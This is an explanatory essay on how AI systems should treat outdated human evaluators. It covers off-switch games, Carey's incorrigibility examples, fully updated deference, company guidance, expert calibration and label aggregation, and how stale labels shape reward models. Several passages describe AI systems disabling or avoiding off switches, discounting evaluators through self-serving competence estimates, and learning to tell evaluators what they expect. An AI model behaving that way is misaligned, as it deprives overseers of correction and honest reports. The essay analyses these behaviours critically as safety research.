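If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she still approves only on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Acting without permission sometimes gives her a payoff of −1, but it also lets her benefit from old code on the old system, which she would have refused if asked without being told what the code was.

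The assistant could do better still if it could tell her which kind of code it had. She would then run the code in the two good cases and refuse it in the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without loss. An AI system that can write an evaluator a page about what has changed since 2025 is much closer to this situation than to the one with no communication. Its main difficulty is getting the evaluator to understand and believe the page.

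Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a second version of the example, three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, are equally likely. Code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on them, and code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average value is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should ask only about code B and run code A without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. Always asking would raise it only to 7/6. Her extra knowledge helps under either arrangement, but it helps more when she can infer from a question that the assistant has code B.

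This result means that a developer can't count on better-informed evaluators to make a system more willing to wait for them. It doesn't mean that keeping evaluators ignorant makes systems safer, because better information can never lower the average payoff under the best joint plan. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything a person cares about, so an assistant that avoids her off switch to maximise them may still be doing something she would object to. Their model assumes that asking her a question doesn't lower the payoff. If asking lowered it by 0.1 in the first off-switch game, she would have to be right 70% of the time, instead of 60%, for waiting to be worthwhile.

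### The case for discounting

Feedback that someone knows to be wrong should not count as right. A system that still trusts the label from early 2025 will tell people that a machine-made solution to a Millennium Prize problem is decades away, when one has already appeared. Milli and colleagues give a similar example about orders, in which a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

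People who oppose letting systems discount their evaluators can agree with all of this. The carmaker can decide in advance that children may not drive, and anyone can check a child's age. A published proof shows that the old label is wrong, so the developer can remove the label. Neither case requires the system to act on its own opinion of an adult evaluator's competence. The two sides disagree about cases where no outside record shows who is right and the system's low estimate of the evaluator is the only reason for overruling her.

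Supporters of discounting reasonably reply that treating every evaluator as fully competent is also an estimate of competence, and the forecasting record suggests it is often a poor one. But people chose that estimate, can see that they chose it, and can change it without the system's agreement, none of which is true of an estimate the system forms for itself.

### A judge of its own judges

A system can misjudge an evaluator in a way that makes the mistake hard to correct. Suppose a system is 95% sure that an action is good. It considers the evaluator equally likely to be competent, meaning she is right 90% of the time, or stale, meaning she is right half the time. If the system's 95% is correct, a competent evaluator would object 14% of the time and a stale one 50% of the time. An objection therefore raises the system's estimate of the probability that she is stale from 50% to 78%. If she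 objects to a second, similar action, the estimate rises to 93%.

The arithmetic is right, given the system's starting point. But if the 95% was a mistake and both actions were bad, a perfectly competent evaluator would have raised the same objections, and the system would have drawn the same conclusion. Each time she correctly disagreed, the system would give her disagreement less weight. After the first objection, the system still puts the chance that the action is good at 89%.

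Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how one programming error can have this effect on orders to stop. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which kind of case it is. In 10% of systems, a sign error has turned the −50 into +54, so the system rates the risky action higher in both kinds of case. The person can order it to stop, but the order only gives it information about which kind of case it is in, and it continues in both. Faulty systems cause the loss of 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, nothing the person does can make the average positive.

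Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and then order the system to stop. A sound system takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action and is stopped, earning 0. The average becomes 0.9. This works because the person no longer has to persuade the system that it should stop.

Carey notes that wrong prior beliefs can cause the same trouble as a sign error, and a low opinion of the evaluator is one such belief. Milli and colleagues' trial period would not reliably catch it. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. When the person orders the better action, the robot records that she did what it predicted, so it passes the test. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will later ignore her orders to stop. Having someone other than the system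 test competence would avoid at least this problem.

The estimate may also be self-serving. In the first off-switch game, a system that puts an evaluator's reliability at 65% has to wait for her, while one that puts it at 55% may act alone. If training has given the system any bias towards finishing tasks, an error of ten percentage points would let it finish without waiting, and such an error would be hard for anyone to detect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the robot's only goal is the person's own.

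Carey's examples all contain a mistake, and the original theorems still apply when the system's beliefs are correct, as defenders of value learning can point out. But people want an off switch mostly for failures the designers didn't foresee. A better objection is that hard-coding is not enough either. In another of Carey's games, the faulty system avoids the situation in which the button works. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't help, because sound systems then shut down as well. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received otherwise works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button raises it even slightly. Carey would like a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system and that the system has a reason to keep, but leaves open how to build one.

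### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game waits because the person knows something about her wishes that it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object that the robot loses this reason to wait once it has learned all it can from her about those wishes. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents their argument as a response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Stuart Russell and colleagues developed the assistance-game approach.

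In the first game, suppose the robot could disable its switch, study the person until it knew for certain whether she would want the action, and then act only if she would. That would be worth 0.6, while waiting for her verdict is worth q − 0.4, which is less unless she never makes a mistake. So the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off now, because it expects to know better later. If further study stops teaching it anything, it will average over its remaining doubts and pursue the result like any fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their robot can learn about its goal only from the person's decision about the switch, and they say other sources of information might give it a reason to disable the switch first.

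One reply is that this outcome is harmless, because if the robot has learned what she wants, 0.6 is more than she would have got by deciding for herself. That is right if the learning process leads to the truth. But if the process always ends in certainty that the action is good, and a bad outcome is worth −10, the robot would expect to gain 1 each time and would lose 3.4 on average. She would see the loss and try to switch the robot off, and the robot would treat that as another of her mistakes. MIRI's argument therefore raises much the same worry as Carey's, that uncertainty makes a system accept correction only as long as the system thinks it can learn from the person correcting it.

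Watching people's choices may also not be enough for the system to learn their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the same action would be best under two different goals, even a perfectly rational person's choice of it can't fully reveal which goal she has. Suppose the two goals seem equally likely at first, and the action is the only best one under her real goal but one of two equally good ones under the other. Seeing her choose it raises the probability of her real goal to only two thirds. The cautious label from early 2025 is ambiguous in the same way, because it could reflect an outdated belief or a preference for caution. A system that assumed the belief was outdated could discount a real preference by mistake.

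The problem arises sooner when an evaluator's knowledge is going out of date. The system learns nothing new about AI from her, and it can tell that it doesn't. If it accepted her orders only because she was informative, each year of technical change would weaken its reason to obey.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their systems

The two companies have published documents describing how their AI systems should behave. Both documents allow a system to disagree openly while accepting correction.

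Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for Claude, its AI system, and uses it in training. In a summary, Anthropic says that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour during the current period of AI development. The document distinguishes this from blind obedience. Claude may object strongly through legitimate channels and decline to take an active part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it may not resist oversight by lying or sabotage. Claude does not owe this duty to people merely because they are talking to it or have seized control of it. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution but speaks only for himself, ranks this kind of safety first among Claude's priorities. He applies it to Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut Claude down,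 withdraw it or train a new model.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidelines for AI behavior, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The revision added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reported. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also says models should be truthful about what they know and what they are unsure of, and sets out which instructions apply when several conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

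The companies differ mainly in how much room they leave for refusal on moral grounds. Anthropic lets Claude decline to help, as a conscientious objector might, as long as it doesn't obstruct. OpenAI relies more on rules about who may give which instructions. It did not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a system may refuse for many reasons of its own, its refusals are also a less clear warning, because its overseers have to work out whether it is acting on principle or malfunctioning.

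Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. OpenAI has also said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026, in Chinese).

### A different forecast, and an order to stop

Applied to outdated evaluators, this guidance and the arithmetic of the games lead to different conduct for each thing that an evaluator might express.

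If an evaluator makes a prediction, the system can state a different one. A system with good evidence that was asked in the summer of 2026 whether AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem should have said that AI might, even if its evaluators preferred to hear that it wouldn't. It should also have given its reasons and said where it disagreed with the evaluators. If it repeated their view to please them, it would withhold the information most likely to update their knowledge. Disagreeing openly doesn't change how much weight anyone's label gets, which the developer still decides.

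When an evaluator approves a plan, the system should examine the forecasts behind the approval. If a foundation wants to fund ten years of work by hand on the Navier-Stokes problem, a system that expects machines to solve it first should say so before any money is spent, and could suggest funding only one year. If the plan were dangerous and not merely wasteful, the system could decline to carry it out. In either case, it may not spend the money on something it thinks is better. If the evaluator rejects a plan that the system favours, the system can argue again with new evidence, but it shouldn't go ahead with the plan.

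An AI system has no grounds to discount an evaluator's values as stale. If they rest on an outdated fact, such as the risk of organ rejection in the kidney example, the system can correct that fact and let her decide whether to change her answer.

An AI system should obey an order to stop even when the reason for the order is false. If a supervisor halts a proof search because she wrongly thinks it is hopeless, the system can show her its progress, and then it should stop. The developer loses some time but can restart the search the next day.

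The games make stopping look easier than it is because they set its value at zero. A system that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records might do real damage. It can warn the person ordering the halt and propose finishing the current step first, as long as that person makes the choice. The order also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. A labeler who prefers an answer that recommends a halt has given an opinion about two pieces of text, and the system needn't treat that opinion as a command.

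A system that knows its supervisor's view of its abilities is out of date should discount her approval, tell her what it can now do, and hold off until she or someone better informed has looked again. Obedience doesn't help if she never orders a stop because she is sure there is no danger.

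## How to find the limits of an evaluator's competence

A developer who doesn't want an AI system to assess its own evaluators needs another way to find out where their judgment is still good. An evaluator's competence boundary is the limit, by subject and time horizon, beyond which her judgments carry little information about what is true. The most direct way to find it is to ask her questions whose answers the developer knows and she doesn't. Few such questions exist for forecasts, so the developer also has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether she agrees with other evaluators or contradicts herself.

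### Test questions with known answers

Around 1990, Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Researchers have since used it on subjects such as volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below.

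These figures divide the possible values into four bands. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bands about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p_k, and let s_k be the actual shares over N test questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the mismatch between them as

T = 2N Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k).

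The expert's calibration score, C, is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if her stated probabilities were right and the questions were independent. (It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. If band k covers a share r_k of the plausible range, her information score on a question is

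I = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / r_k),

averaged over all the questions. Her weight is proportional to C × I, but falls to zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score of its own.

Suppose two evaluators answer ten questions about AI, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, A answers 25, 50 and 75 every time, and B answers 35, 45 and 55.

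| | True answers in each band | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 97% |
| B | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 3% |

B's information score is three times A's, but four of the ten true answers were above B's high figure. She had expected one in twenty to fall above it, so her estimates get almost no weight.

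*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution outscored their students on technical questions. The paper also criticises early tests of the classical model because researchers judged the combined forecasts with the same formula and questions they had used to set the experts' weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) avoided reusing questions by setting the weights on 80% of them and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat forecasts that gave every expert equal weight in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least that many wins would be only 0.1%. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated. Colson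 and Cooke still scored them with the model's own formula, but they cite an earlier analysis that used a different measure and found that the weighted forecast's median was closer to the truth 74% of the time.

AI results tend to rise together, so one unexpectedly good year can push most of the true answers to an evaluator's test questions into the same band. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should have failed. In one real study, 21 questions about political violence in different regions and periods were equivalent to only about 11 independent questions. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never make the test equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

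Calleo's correction for this makes the calibration score fairer, but it didn't make the combined forecasts more accurate in the simulations. The uncorrected score was too low for everyone, but it still gave the worst experts the least weight. A developer could therefore get good forecasts from the uncorrected weights while misjudging how well an evaluator reasons.

### How much an evaluator's confidence reveals

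Test results support Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo analysed another 45 studies, in which 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

Confidence may be more useful for comparing one expert's answers with each other. One version of the classical model gives an expert more weight on questions where her ranges are narrower. It scored higher than a version with a fixed weight for each expert in 14 of the 33 studies, the same in 13 and lower in six, but those scores came from the same questions used to set the weights. Once an evaluator has passed a test, a developer might use her confidence to sort her labels, but it shouldn't replace the test.

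### When evaluators agree

Developers often have several labels for the same item but no correct answer to compare them with. Doctors' records have the same problem, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows a patient's true response.

Their method starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's choice. It then repeats two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step uses the current guesses to estimate θ_m(v | k), the probability that evaluator m answers v when the truth is k. The other step uses those estimates to improve the guesses:

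P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ π_k · Π θ_m(v_m | k),

where π_k is how common k is among the true answers, v_m is evaluator m's answer, and Π multiplies over all the evaluators. The steps repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose the correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One evaluator, who is right 90% of the time, answers yes, while two who are each right 60% of the time answer no. The odds in favour of yes are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1, so the method picks the better evaluator's answer over the majority's. In a simulation with five labels per item, the method scored 0.944 and majority voting scored 0.873, according to *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026).

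*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method assumes evaluators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. A shared outdated belief breaks this assumption. Suppose five evaluators answer 100 questions, 30 of which are about AI. Four share an outdated view of AI and get all 30 wrong. The fifth gets them right, and all five answer the other 70 correctly.

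The method starts from the majority's choices, so it first estimates that the four are 100% accurate and the fifth is 70% accurate, when the true figures are the reverse. Repeating the steps confirms these estimates. Four independent evaluators who each erred 30% of the time would all be wrong together on fewer than 1% of questions, so the method treats the four's agreement on the 30 disputed questions as strong evidence that they are right. A developer who removed the apparent outlier would lose the only evaluator whose knowledge was current, a danger that *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) also points out.

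Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each evaluator behaves the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. If someone was right 95% of the time before a regime change and 55% afterwards, with equal numbers of labels from each period, the method would at best estimate 75%, which is wrong for both periods.

Agreement among AI judges can be misleading. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on how often two AI models would accept the same false claim. On a set of film reviews, the true rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on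 one question in 20 million, but with a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong on one in 66. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

### When evaluators disagree

When evaluators disagree, a developer knows where to look but not who is wrong. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

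The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor. The ICCs ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for "boundaries", which covered how clearly an answer acknowledged the chatbot's limits. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability for boundaries only to 0.223.

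The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the chatbot's answers a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that to score high, the chatbot had to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider both views reasonable within psychiatric practice. A developer who averaged a 2 and a 4 from these psychiatrists would get a 3, which matches neither one's standard.

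The ICC could have been just as low if one psychiatrist had known about a new treatment and the others hadn't. In that case, the developer would have had good reason to prefer that psychiatrist's ratings. The interviews made it possible to tell a difference in standards from a difference in knowledge, which a developer can't do with scores alone.

### Contradictions and repeated questions

A contradiction reveals an error even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose an evaluator gives AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 and a 3% chance by 2030. At least one estimate must be wrong, since anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2030. The AI researchers' forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations, which were 69 years apart, are a similar warning sign.

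Gorbett and colleagues tested how many errors such checks can find. They gave AI models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both also accept the true claim. The six contradictions prove that the judges share errors. In the other four pairs, they may have accepted only the false claim, which is as consistent as accepting only the true one, so the check can't detect the error. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The figure was as low as 5% for one type of judge that had been trained on both claims in each pair.

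Stale beliefs are often consistent too. Someone who thinks AI can't do original mathematics will answer every question about it with a low probability, and those answers will be consistent with each other.

A developer can also show an evaluator an old pair of answers again without telling her which she chose. If she now reverses her choice, the old label may be out of date, but people also change their answers for no clear reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that they did so 32% of the time after three days. If a re-test of 75 labels after two years found that 45% had changed, the extra 13 percentage points could still be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about eight points. Comparing topics would help, because an evaluator who reverses far more of her labels about AI than about cooking probably isn't just careless.

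The re-test can't detect staleness in an evaluator who has learned nothing new, because she will give the same outdated answer twice and appear reliable. A re-test is useful only if the developer also recorded when she gave each label and which period it concerned.

### Alarms for drift

As forecasts resolve, a developer can watch for a lasting change in an evaluator's errors. A standard tool from industrial quality control is the cumulative sum:

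S = max(0, previous S + error − k).

Here the error is how far the outcome exceeded her forecast, measured in standard deviations of her past errors. The allowance k stops small errors from adding up, and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, five successive forecasts might go as follows:

| Forecast | Error | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
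| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The fifth forecast triggers the alarm. No single error was remarkable, but together they suggest that she now expects too little.

If her errors were independent, followed a bell curve and still averaged zero, the alarm would sound falsely about once every 340 forecasts. If their average had risen by one standard deviation, the alarm would take about eight forecasts to sound. A threshold of 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every 930 forecasts but lengthen the delay to about ten forecasts.

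These figures are too optimistic for AI, where one new model can settle five questions at once and set off the alarm. A developer could reduce this problem by averaging each month's errors and entering the average as a single error. Each subject also needs its own sum, and a second sum with the signs reversed would catch forecasts that are too high, like those for hydrogen. The main limitation is delay, since an error in a five-year forecast doesn't appear for five years.

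### How far ahead any information remains

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, proposes a forecastability profile, which measures how much the available information reduces uncertainty about an outcome at each horizon h:

F(h) = H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the information).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In bits, it is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. A developer could use the same formula to measure how much an evaluator's verdicts reveal. If yes and no are equally common and she is equally accurate on both, her profile might look like this:

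| Horizon | How often she is right | Information in her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 1 year | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 3 years | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 5 years | 50% | 0 bits |

If the developer considers anything under 0.05 bits not worth using, the limit of the evaluator's competence lies between one and three years. Catt proves that no forecasting method can gain more, on average, than the information available at a given horizon, so processing her three-year verdicts more cleverly wouldn't help much.

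Information can fade with distance and then return. In Catt's example of a series with a yearly cycle, useful information exists for one to four months ahead and again for 11 to 13 months, but not in between. Evaluators with low accuracy can also be informative. An evaluator who is right only 25% of the time provides 0.19 bits, the same as one who is right 75% of the time, because a developer who knows this can reverse the evaluator's answers.

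To estimate an evaluator's profile, a developer needs many resolved forecasts at each horizon. When the record is short, the profile's general shape is more reliable than the exact point where it crosses a threshold. A single profile is also valid only if the process behind the events stays the same. If that process changes, the old profile may show how far ahead the evaluator could forecast before the change, but not how far ahead she can forecast now.

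### Questions that take decades to settle

No method can score a forecast for 2060 until 2060. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 53 papers on combining expert forecasts and found that only 22 had evaluated the forecasts with a formal measure. In many cases nobody could check the answers, as with a forecast of changes in rainfall over the next million years. The classical model also has this problem, because it assumes that skill on its test questions carries over to the questions people most want experts to answer, whose answers seldom become known.

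Short-run tests can still show whether an evaluator knows the current state of her subject and whether the first steps in her reasoning have turned out as she expected. Failing them is a bad sign for her long-range forecasts too, since a forecast that starts from false beliefs about the present is less likely to be right. It is much weaker evidence in her favor if she passes. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no link to views on long-run risks, and Tetlock's specialists kept an advantage over 25 years on nuclear proliferation but had none on borders.

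A short-run result can help decide between two long-run views only if they led to different predictions about it. Suppose one evaluator expects AI to do most mathematical research by 2050 and another expects people to still be doing most of it. If the first gave some result in 2027 a 60% chance and the second gave it 20%, that result happening would triple the odds in favour of the first view. Three independent results like that would multiply the odds by 27, though a regime change in the 2030s could still prove the first evaluator wrong.

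A developer should look for test questions whose answers would differ depending on which long-run view is right, and ask evaluators in advance which results would change their minds. If there are no such questions, the developer should record an evaluator's competence as untested. An untested evaluator may still be reliable, and an AI system's forecast for 2060 is untested too.

### A competence map for one evaluator

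Suppose the developer examines the evaluator who, in early 2025, preferred the answer that AI was decades away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. The developer collects her other forecasts, groups them by subject and horizon, and compares them with a simple rule that extends the latest trend. The figures below are invented. As before, a positive error means her probability was too low, and a lower Brier score is better.

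| Subject and horizon | Forecasts scored | Average outcome minus probability | Her Brier score | The rule's Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities, up to 1 year | 40 | +0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 | Expects too little |
| AI abilities, 1 to 5 years | 12 | +0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Expects too little |
| AI abilities, over 10 years | 0 | – | – | – | Untested |
| Business use of AI, up to 1 year | 30 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | Reliable |
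| Business use of AI, 1 to 5 years | 8 | +0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | Too few to tell |
| Elections, up to 1 year | 25 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.19 | Reliable |

The 40 short-range forecasts about AI abilities are weaker evidence than 40 independent forecasts would be. If each pair of n errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With ρ = 0.1, the 40 forecasts are as informative as about eight independent ones. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average error of +0.32 is then about 2.3 standard errors from zero, rather than the five it would be if the errors were independent. That is still fairly good evidence that her forecasts are too low.

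The label from early 2025 concerned what AI would do by the end of 2027, almost three years later, so it belongs in the second row. The developer has good reason to correct it or give it less weight in training. If the evaluator also labelled answers about how many companies would buy AI software within a year, those labels belong in the fourth row and can keep their full weight.

Her approval of the ten-year Navier-Stokes programme is harder to place on the map, because her record gives reason to doubt her forecasts for the early years and doesn't cover the later years. The developer should ask her whether she would still approve the programme if those forecasts were wrong. If she would, her approval rests on a value, which the map doesn't measure.

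Each row needs a date, because the map can go stale too. If the alarm for business use of AI sounded in 2027, the developer would need to retest her before relying on the fourth row.

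## What stale labels do to a reward model, and how they can be reweighted or reinterpreted

Once a developer has used a competence map to identify doubtful labels, they can give those labels less weight, leave them out, or try to work out what the evaluators would have preferred if they had known the facts. Any of these choices can change what the reward model learns, and sometimes reverse it.

### From an 80% majority to a trained system

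If g is answer A's score minus answer B's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the share of evaluators who prefer A as σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g).

Suppose 80% of evaluators in early 2025 preferred answer A, which said that AI was decades away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Training settles on the gap that reproduces this share:

g = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Hiring more evaluators doesn't help if they hold the same belief. With n labels, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5/√n, so it falls from 0.25 with 100 labels to 0.025 with 10,000. The extra labels make the developer more certain of the gap but leave it at 1.39.

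The next stage of training can turn this majority into near unanimity. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the ideal trained system. It gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. With a gap of 1.39, each unit of β multiplies the odds of A over B by four:

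| Share of answers like A before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a system already confident in its knowledge will shift very little. In the bottom row, this confidence protects the system under light training but not under heavy training.

A developer can get a similar effect without changing the system by having it write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If 30% of its answers are like A, and these always score higher than the others, the highest-scoring of four answers will be like A 76% of the time.

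Training can make outdated answers more common even when the reward model scores up-to-date answers higher on average. Suppose every up-to-date answer scores 0.2, while outdated answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The outdated answers average only 0.05, so light training makes them rarer. With stronger training, at β = 1, the average of e^(β × score) is about 2.5 for outdated answers and 1.2 for up-to-date ones, so outdated answers become more common.

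### Learning what evaluators believe

Most of the evidence that systems learn to match people's beliefs concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises an analysis of existing labels, which found that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences and tends to be worse in larger models. In their own experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

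An outdated belief that evaluators share is harder to spot than sycophancy. A tester can detect sycophancy by changing a hint about the user's opinion and seeing whether the answer changes. But the evaluators' shared belief about AI affects the scores even if no user mentions it, so the system may give everyone the same outdated answer.

Better feedback would not necessarily prevent this. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe. An honest system gives the answer it considers most probable, while what they call an evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. The two systems behave identically on code she can judge, but if the code contains a bug too subtle for her to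 find, the honest system reports it and the simulator calls the code correct.

One paper proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that scores as well as possible on her feedback under any change of conditions is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer it predicts she will rate highest. An honest answer scores lower wherever she predictably errs. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the truth is still the best guess at her verdict. Errors from an outdated belief are much easier to predict, because the same belief produces all of them.

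Their other main result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Training may still produce the simulator if she would be wrong in some situation it didn't cover and the training method has no way to choose between systems that perform equally well. Suppose that for years evaluators correctly said that AI would not solve a famous open problem within 12 months. A system that answered all those questions correctly could have learned to forecast mathematics or to forecast the evaluators' answers. Its developer couldn't tell which until the evaluators got such a question wrong.

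The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, and it applies only to training methods based on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest that feedback based on a system's internal workings might help.

### How much depends on the assumed competence

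To reweight the labels, a developer needs some account of who was informed. Suppose a share r of the labels comes from informed evaluators, whose choices reflect the gap that the developer wants to learn. The rest come from people with an outdated view of AI, who pick A 95% of the time. Then

0.8 = r·σ(g) + 0.95·(1 − r).

If r is 0.3, the outdated evaluators account for 66.5 of the 80 percentage points. The other 13.5 points come from the informed 30%, which means that 45% of them preferred A. The table gives the result for other values of r:

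| Assumed share of informed labels (r) | Informed evaluators who preferred A | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 0.3 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 57.5% | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 65% | +0.62 |
| 1 | 80% | +1.39 |

Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the sign of the gap, and at 0.2 the gap is the exact opposite of the original one. The labels can't determine r, because every value from about 0.16 to 1 fits the 80% perfectly. The gap also depends on how often outdated evaluators pick A. If they did so 90% of the time instead of 95%, the gap at r = 0.3 would be +0.27 instead of −0.20. A developer therefore has to estimate both r and this rate from other evidence, such as test questions.

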